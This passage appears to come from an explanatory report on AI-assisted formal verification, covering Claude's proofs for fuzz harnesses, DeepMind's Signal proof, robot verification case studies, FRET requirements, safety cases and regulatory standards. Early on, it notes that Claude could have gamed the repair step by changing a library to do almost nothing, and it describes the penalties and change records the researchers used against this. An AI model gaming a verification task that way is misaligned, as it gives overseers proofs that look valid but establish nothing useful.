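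Each fuzz test has a harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Lim and colleagues describe how Anthropic and Theorem turned harnesses into theorems:

1. They compiled the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. Added checks made the program crash if it ever used memory illegally.
2. A tool combined this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generated the statement to prove. It requires the program to end normally, without a crash or a failed check, on every input smaller than 64 MB.
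3. Claude wrote a proof, and the proof checker Rocq checked it.
4. If Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library. The tool then generated a new statement for the repaired program, and Claude had to prove that one.

Claude could have cheated in the last step by changing the library so that it did almost nothing. The researchers therefore penalised repairs, gave credit for proving which inputs a repair affected, and kept a record of every change.

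Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to try. Some harnesses test for more than crashes, for example that a file is unchanged after compression and decompression, and their proofs cover those requirements too.

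OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. The researchers ran 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the differences, in about 850 programs, were known edge cases. This test was useful even with the proof, because a proof can't reveal that the formal description differs from the Python people actually use.

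OpenNET and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, put the total length of the library proofs at 180 million lines, but Keles puts it at a billion. The lower figure is much more plausible, because Lim and colleagues put a typical proof at about 600,000 lines, and 239 proofs of that length would total 143 million. At the seL4 team's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, people would have needed 18,000 person-years to write 180 million lines. But length is a bad measure of a proof's value. One of Claude's typical proofs is about as long as all the seL4 proofs combined were several years after the first one, but it establishes much less.

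The 239 proofs alone don't establish a success rate, because Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude failed to verify. "A few weeks" doesn't establish a price either, because that depends on how much computing Claude used. Lim and colleagues list the cost of running the model among the things that still have to improve before verification becomes routine.

### One legal way to use a library

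Lim and colleagues object that a harness usually tests only one way of using a library. In their invented example, a library holds 64 bytes of data, and a program can request some of them at a time. The library should limit each request to the number of bytes left, but it mistakenly limits each one to the total of 64.

The harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. Nothing can go wrong on a first read, so the proof succeeds. But reading in pieces is a normal way to use such a library, and a program that reads 40 bytes and then asks for another 40 gets the remaining 24, followed by 16 bytes from memory that doesn't belong to the data.

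Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that turn the input into any legal sequence of requests, so that one proof would cover every program that uses the library properly. An AI system works out the rules of legal use from the code and its documentation and states the rules about order in temporal logic. The researchers checked the resulting harnesses by hand and published them for 29 libraries as a challenge to others. These proofs will be harder, since they must cover sequences of any length. The October proofs were so cheap partly because developers had already written the harnesses for another purpose, and nobody had to decide what else the libraries should do.

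Google DeepMind's agents have worked on a more demanding specification. Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) reports that the company's AlphaProof Code wrote over three million lines of proof in Lean, covering the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts the proof at about 6.5 million lines, perhaps because it counts different files. It adds that the verified program was a harness for one-to-one messaging and did not include all of Signal's library.

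### Which costs have fallen

Writing proofs now takes much less human effort. Succinct, a cryptography company, found that Claude could prove theorems about the company's protocols with little human help. The work exposed an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics, where the company had claimed a slightly stronger form of secrecy than it had achieved. But the company explains in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that writing the definitions and statements people have to trust was harder than producing the proofs.

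AI can draft specifications too, but somebody has to read them. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications. A company that saves money on proof writers may have to spend some of it on people who read specifications carefully.

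Models of computers remain expensive to build, but many proofs can share one. All 239 library proofs used the same models of RISC-V and Linux. Most servers and desktop computers have x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what two security firms believe is the first published proof to cover an entire x86 program running on Linux. The firms used leading AI models guided by human experts.

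Maintenance is harder to judge. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), an earlier approach based on the automatic solver Z3 did not work well for whole programs, partly because proofs tended to break after small edits. AI should help a lot with this. Claude already had to prove new statements about the libraries it repaired, and a company could have it do the same after every update. But if an update changes what the software is supposed to do, people also have to revise the specification and check it again.

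Suppose that writing the proof accounted for $2 million of the $2.5 million cost of verifying the braking controller, and the specification and the model of the brakes accounted for the other $500,000. If AI cuts the cost of the proof by 99% and leaves the rest unchanged, the total falls to $520,000. A hundredfold cut in the cost of the proof therefore makes verification less than five times cheaper.

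| Fleet size above which verification pays | At $2.5 million | At $520,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only the company's losses | 9,375 cars | 1,950 cars |
| Counting everyone's losses | 3,125 cars | 650 cars |
| Company's losses, after the extra testing | 18,750 cars | 3,900 cars |
| Everyone's losses, after the extra testing | 6,250 cars | 1,300 cars |

At the lower price, the company with 4,500 cars should buy the proof in its own interest, even after doing the extra testing. But regular updates could make the proof too expensive again. If each update needed $50,000 of work on the specification and the brake model, a year of monthly updates would cost more than the original verification.

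### From libraries to robots

Robots and cars use libraries like the ones Claude verified, for instance to unpack images or read messages. A bug in one of them can crash the program that applies the brakes, or let an attacker take it over, so cheap proofs that these libraries never misuse memory are directly useful. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends applying AI tools to small, widely used programs of this kind, with concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified versions. The economic test supports both parts of this advice, because one proof can benefit many users, but only if they replace the old library with the repaired one.

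The models behind the October proofs cover one program doing one thing at a time, whereas a robot typically runs many programs at once. The rover's late braking came from the timing between its sensor and its controller, and a proof about either of them alone would not have revealed it. The library theorems also don't limit how long a program can take. A program that takes ten minutes to finish still ends normally, but a brake command has to arrive within a fraction of a second. For seL4, researchers used a separate analysis to calculate the longest time each operation can take.

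Robot developers also lack a ready-made specification like a fuzz harness, since "never crashes" refers to the program and not the vehicle. They usually have requirements in ordinary prose. In *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues combined an earlier version of Claude with an automatic verifier to check such requirements. They tried this on nine systems from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin that link software to physical equipment, and so are closer to robotics than a compression library is.

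AI could also take over much of the work in proofs about motion. Mitsch and colleagues had to supply the invariants for their ground robots by hand, and a language model could now suggest candidates for the prover to accept or reject. Their stopping-distance theorem applies to any vehicle that meets its assumptions, so nobody has to prove it again for each robot. But engineers still have to measure how hard each robot brakes, with its own tyres and load, on the floors where it will work, and that costs as much as it did before.

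## Combining proof with tests, and what regulators accept

Proofs depend on physical tests for figures such as braking power, and formal methods can also help with testing. Engineers can run the corridor rover through a thousand simulated corridors and have a program check every log against □(obstacle ⟹ ○○ stopped) to decide which runs passed. They can also turn a counterexample into a test, for instance by simulating the two people who cross the corridor and checking whether the rover, running its real software, sets off towards the second. They can then use logs from the field to check whether the proof's assumptions hold.

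### A robot that hands things to people

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), Webster, Western and colleagues used model checking, simulation and physical experiments to check BERT 2, a robot that passes an object to a human co-worker. The robot should let go only when its sensors report that the person is looking at the object, has a hand in the right place and is pulling. Another requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed. The researchers checked the same requirements with all three methods and treated any disagreement as a sign that a model, the simulator or the wording of a requirement was wrong.

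| Evidence, in the order they produced it | Handovers that succeed |
|---|---|
| Model checking with guessed sensor reliability | 99.9995% |
| 100 simulations | 80% |
| 100 handovers to ten volunteers | 88% |
| 500 simulations with a corrected simulator | 87.8% |
| Model checking with a corrected model | 88.0% |

The simulated robot kept dropping the object, a fault missing from the formal model. But the real gripper failed in only 3 of 100 trials, so the simulator had exaggerated the problem. In experiments with volunteers, the pressure sensor missed the person's pull in 7 of 98 handovers and the location sensor failed in 3 of 98.

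When the researchers put these sensor failure rates into the formal model, the result hardly changed. In the model, each sensor kept taking readings until the robot timed out after 100 seconds, so a single false reading rarely mattered. The experimenters, however, had counted failures per handover. With one reading per sensor, the model gave a success rate of (91/98) × (95/98), or 90.0%. Accounting for the 2% of handovers in which the gripper had failed reduced this to 88.2%.

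The last 0.2% came from one crash in the 500 simulations, which happened when the robot's motion planner didn't respond in time. At that rate, 100 physical trials would have had only an 18% chance of revealing it.

The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted both the simulator and the formal model to fit the experiments. The disagreements were more useful, since each one exposed a mistake. The results do show that the robot misses its 95% target.

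The experiments don't settle a more important safety question: whether the robot ever lets go before the person is ready. The model checker gave a probability of 1 that it never does, but the researchers had set the rate at which a sensor wrongly reports readiness to zero in the model. The experiments could not measure that rate because every volunteer was ready every time.

### A different tool for each part

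In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020), Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues divided the verification by component instead of checking one requirement in several ways. They took a simulation of NASA's Mars rover and added an agent that decides where to drive. The rover patrols three waypoints, skips any with too much radiation, and should keep its arm and mast closed in high wind.

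The researchers used a model checker for agent programs to show that whenever the agent sets off for a waypoint, it eventually believes it has arrived. They used the verification language Dafny to show that a model of the agent's interface selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready. They used another model checker to examine the messages between the agent and the programs that move the hardware. They could not feasibly verify those programs' C++ and Python code, so they added runtime monitors. One monitor checks the Dafny model's rule that conditions count as "fine" when wind speed and radiation are both below 5.

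The study showed that several tools together can cover a system that no single tool could handle, but it reports no faults found this way. Cardoso and colleagues also left linking the tools' results for future work. The link matters because, as with the agent that replaced a pilot, a proof about an agent's beliefs doesn't show where the vehicle is.

*Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to link proofs and tests of different components. Engineers write down in logic what each component assumes and guarantees, then use these statements to guide its verification, whether by proof or by testing. For example, if the agent assumes that its position estimate is accurate to within half a metre, the component that produces the estimate has to guarantee that accuracy. If that component can only be tested, engineers can at least see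 that the agent relies on an assumption that has not been proved.

### Writing requirements that a tool can check

All of this depends on requirements precise enough to check. NASA's FRET accepts sentences with fixed slots for the operating mode, the condition, the component, the timing and the response. One example is "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped". FRET translates each sentence into temporal logic and illustrates it with a diagram and a small simulator, so engineers can see whether it means what they intended.

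Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020), in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, tried FRET on ten problems that Lockheed Martin had published to test formal tools. One requirement concerned an autopilot that holds an aircraft at a steady roll angle. If the aircraft is tilted more than 30 degrees when the pilot switches the hold on, the autopilot should hold it at 30. The researchers' first version of the rule applied only at moments when the two conditions (hold on, tilt over 30 degrees) became jointly true, and their second applied for as long as both stayed true. FRET's explanations helped them see the difference, and they eventually tied the rule to the moment when the hold begins.

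The researchers could express 69 of the 74 requirements and ran a model checker on 64. It proved 23, found counterexamples to 23 and left 18 undecided, including all four requirements for a neural network. Some counterexamples exposed a conflict between requirements. Others were impossible. The researchers had simplified the cosine function to "some number between −1 and 1", so the tool reported a fault that could occur only if the cosine of 0 were 0.

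*Plenty to FRET About* describes a robot that helps people get dressed. The robot was a harder case because its 146 requirements came from a hazard analysis written in ordinary prose. After ten weeks the researchers had reduced these to 117 distinct formal requirements, because several hazards often called for the same response. They had to replace vague words with numbers. In one requirement "in a timely manner" became "within 30 seconds", and detecting possible collisions with "a high level of accuracy" became detecting them with a probability of at least 0.9.

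The numbers came from an expert's experience in the laboratory. The second requirement is surely too weak for a machine that touches people, since a robot that overlooked one possible collision in ten would satisfy it. But a reviewer can object to a threshold of 0.9 much more easily than to "a high level of accuracy".

FRET can also check whether any robot could satisfy all the requirements at once. In this project, it found a conflict between confirming an unclear command immediately and first checking it in more than one way, such as by speech and gesture. It also showed that the requirements did not specify the robot's starting state in enough detail. However, the check ignores probabilities and ran out of time on some groups of requirements.

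Tests can correct a specification too. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotic arm designed to grasp spent rocket stages. The researchers built runtime monitors from the arm's requirements, and running them in simulation and on a physical test bed exposed bugs in those requirements. For an aircraft engine controller, 14 prose requirements grew to 42 after the researchers talked to the manufacturer's engineers and read its test cases. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes a more automatic route, in which another tool, Ogma, takes FRET's specifications as input.

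### A safety case for a delivery robot

A safety case brings the different kinds of evidence together. Imagine a robot that carries groceries along pavements at up to 1.5 m/s, roughly walking pace. A remote operator has to approve each road crossing. Its safety case might rest on six claims:

| Claim | Most suitable evidence | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot always leaves itself room to stop before any obstacle it has detected | Proof, with a monitor on each speed command | Relies on the braking and detection claims |
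| Its brakes deliver at least 1.5 m/s² on wet pavement | Physical tests, then logs of every stop | Ice and worn tyres |
| It detects every person within 1.2 m of its path | Staged trials, simulation and field data | Unusual people, clothing and weather |
| It enters a road only after the operator approves that crossing | Model checking with lost, late and repeated messages | The operator may be wrong |
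| If it loses contact while crossing, it continues to the far kerb and stops there | Model checking of the decision, physical tests of the movement | The kerb may be blocked |
| The hazard list covers the serious ways it could hurt someone | Review by engineers, wheelchair users and guide-dog owners | Hazards that nobody thought of |

The 1.2 m in the detection claim comes from the rover's stopping formula. With an acceleration of 1 m/s², a reaction time of 0.15 s and the wet-pavement braking figure, the robot needs 1.14 m to stop from full speed.

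A model checker could find a conflict between two of these claims. If somebody leaves a pushchair at the far kerb, the robot must stop for it, but must also keep going until it is off the road. The engineers have to decide what the robot should do, perhaps return to the near kerb.

Detection is the weakest claim. Suppose the company stages 3,000 encounters and the robot detects the person every time. By the 3/n rule, it may still miss up to one person in 1,000. If 500 robots each meet 40 people in their path every day, that rate would mean up to 20 misses a day, and the proof about stopping would not help in any of them.

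After launch, the fleet would meet 20,000 people a day, so 150 days without a miss would support a limit of one in a million. But the company needs evidence before launch, and a way to notice misses, such as a bumper that records every contact. It could also change the robot so that safety depends less on detection. Halving the speed would quarter the energy of an impact, and a padded front would soften it further. Crash tests could then support a claim that most collisions would be harmless.

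The safety case for an inspection rover in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, by Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, has a similar weak point. They identified 25 hazards and derived three main requirements. They proved in under 20 seconds that the rover's design never lets the battery run out. They also proved that the rover visits every reachable hot spot, but only on grids of up to four by four squares, because larger grids took too long.

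Researchers verifying a rover proved that its planner never chooses a route through a known obstacle. They could not prove that the rover never hits an obstacle, because they had no model of its vision system. Physical testing was needed to check whether the rover located itself correctly.

For each proof, Bourbouh and colleagues also had to justify that the formula matched the prose requirement, that the tools were trustworthy and that the models in different tools described the same rover. Much of this was manual review, which someone has to repeat when the design changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) presents a tool that turns a model checker's results into part of a safety case and regenerates that part when the specification or the results change.

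### What the standards ask for

In 1995 Bowen and Hinchey answered the belief that formal methods are unnecessary by pointing out that some standards demand them. Britain's Ministry of Defence had gone furthest. Its interim standard 00-55, issued in 1991, required them for safety-critical military software. The ministry later replaced this approach with one that asks for a safety case and lets the developer choose the methods. Today most standards accept or recommend formal methods without requiring them:

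| Standard | What it covers | Position on formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with its supplement DO-333 | Aircraft software | Accepted |
| EN 50128 (2011), which EN 50716 replaced in 2023 | Railway software | EN 50128 "highly recommended" them at the two highest safety levels |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | Recommended at all but the lowest safety level |
| ISO 26262 | Electronic systems in road vehicles | Formal verification recommended at the two highest of four safety levels |
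| Common Criteria | Security of computer products | Required at the highest of seven levels |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | Accepted as evidence in a safety case |

"Highly recommended" is stronger than it sounds, because a railway team that doesn't use the technique has to justify what it does instead.

DO-333 is the most useful of these texts for a company that wants regulators to accept its proofs. It lets formal analysis replace some reviews and tests, provided that the method never reports a false property as true and that the developer justifies every assumption. The developer still has to test the software on the real hardware. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380 before DO-333 appeared in 2011.

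The IEEE, an engineers' association, authorised work on the standard IEEE 7009 in 2017 and published it in 2024. It covers fail-safe design, meaning mechanisms that bring a failing autonomous system to a safe state. The corridor rover's runtime monitor is one such mechanism.

So Bowen and Hinchey's reply was only partly right. A company can usually get its product approved without formal methods, unless it wants the highest security rating. But a proof can still help with approval when it isn't required, and for aircraft it can already replace other evidence.

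### Rules for driverless cars

Road-vehicle regulators rely mainly on audits and tests. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in a lane, nevertheless contains a requirement that a theorem prover could use. In its original form, the car had to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cut in front of it if the time to collision was more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The other driver's sideways movement also had to be visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Multiplying by v turns the time into a distance, v²/(2 × 6) + 0.35v. This is the rover's stopping formula without the acceleration, for a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a difference of 10 m/s, the car has to cope with a gap of anything more than about 11.8 m. The regulation has authorities check this by audit and physical tests, although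 a manufacturer could also prove it for a model of its controller.

The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety concept with tests, and require evidence that any simulation is credible. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust but leaves the technical methods largely to standards. Cars remain mostly under the vehicle rules.

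Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a target for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The regulator mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls like Waymo's. States can add their own conditions, as California does with its permits.

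None of these instruments requires formal verification. "Careful and competent" would be very hard to write as a formula, so a manufacturer would first have to break it down into narrower rules about gaps, speeds and giving way.

### Certifying decisions as well as machinery

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Michael Fisher and five co-authors argue that existing standards omit much of what an autonomous system has to do. Regulations for aircraft and cars assume that a trained pilot or driver will behave professionally, so nobody has written down what that means. Certification also usually assumes that engineers can list all the hazards in advance and that the list won't change, which may not be true for a robot that learns new behaviour at work.

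Fisher and the co-authors propose dividing the system's control into three layers:

- **Reactions** are low-level responses to the surroundings, such as an autopilot holding its height.
- **Rules** are explicit instructions for normal situations, such as the Rules of the Air.
- **Principles** guide the system when the rules don't fit, as airmanship guides a pilot.

The car stuck behind a badly parked vehicle in Singapore shows how this would work. Its reactions keep it steady in the lane, and its rules forbid crossing the double white line. Its principles determine whether it may cross anyway when the road is clear and it would otherwise wait forever.

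A regulator could assess each layer separately with a suitable method, such as proofs about motion for the reactions and model checking for the rules. Because the system's decisions are explicit, an investigator could also find out why it broke a rule. A car that speeds because it misread the limit has a different fault from one that speeds to escape a collision. The framework's choice of what to verify starts from how authorities license and assess human operators.

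The principles are much harder to certify, because somebody has to rank them first. The article reports that German law did not permit drivers to exceed the speed limit even in a life-threatening emergency, because speeding might endanger someone else. Another country could reasonably decide the opposite. A model checker can verify that a car follows a given ranking, but not that the ranking is right.

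### Should regulators require formal evidence?

The best argument for requiring formal proof is that a regulator can rerun the proof checker without trusting the company, whereas it cannot repeat millions of miles of test driving. The company must also state its requirements and assumptions to produce a proof, and the regulator can then question them. A company that bears only part of the cost of an accident may not pay for a worthwhile proof unless it has to.

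Opponents can point to the cost, which could keep small companies out of the market, and to the shortage of experts. The inspection rover's safety case took four formal-methods experts, although the rover was only a design. A regulator would need similar experts to read the specifications. Gleirscher and colleagues consider structured safety cases a successful way to win regulatory acceptance, but laborious to create and complicated to maintain, and they think formal methods could help with these problems. They also cite an earlier survey, which found that existing formal approaches for robots did not provide "sufficient evidence for public trust and certification".

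False assurance is a more serious worry. A company could truthfully advertise a robot like BERT 2 as formally verified never to let go too early, even though the verification assumes that its sensors never wrongly report that a person is ready. If the law required a proof, companies would have a reason to prove the easiest property that satisfied it.

A general requirement for proof would therefore be a mistake, at least for now, because it would either exclude systems that rely on learned perception or encourage proofs of trivial properties about them. A narrower requirement would be easier to defend. Regulators could require manufacturers to write a few critical rules formally, such as those for stopping distance and for obeying a remote operator, list the assumptions behind each rule, and record whether those assumptions hold in service. Proof would be compulsory only where a credible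 model exists, as it does for braking. Small companies could use the published stopping-distance theorem to meet that requirement.
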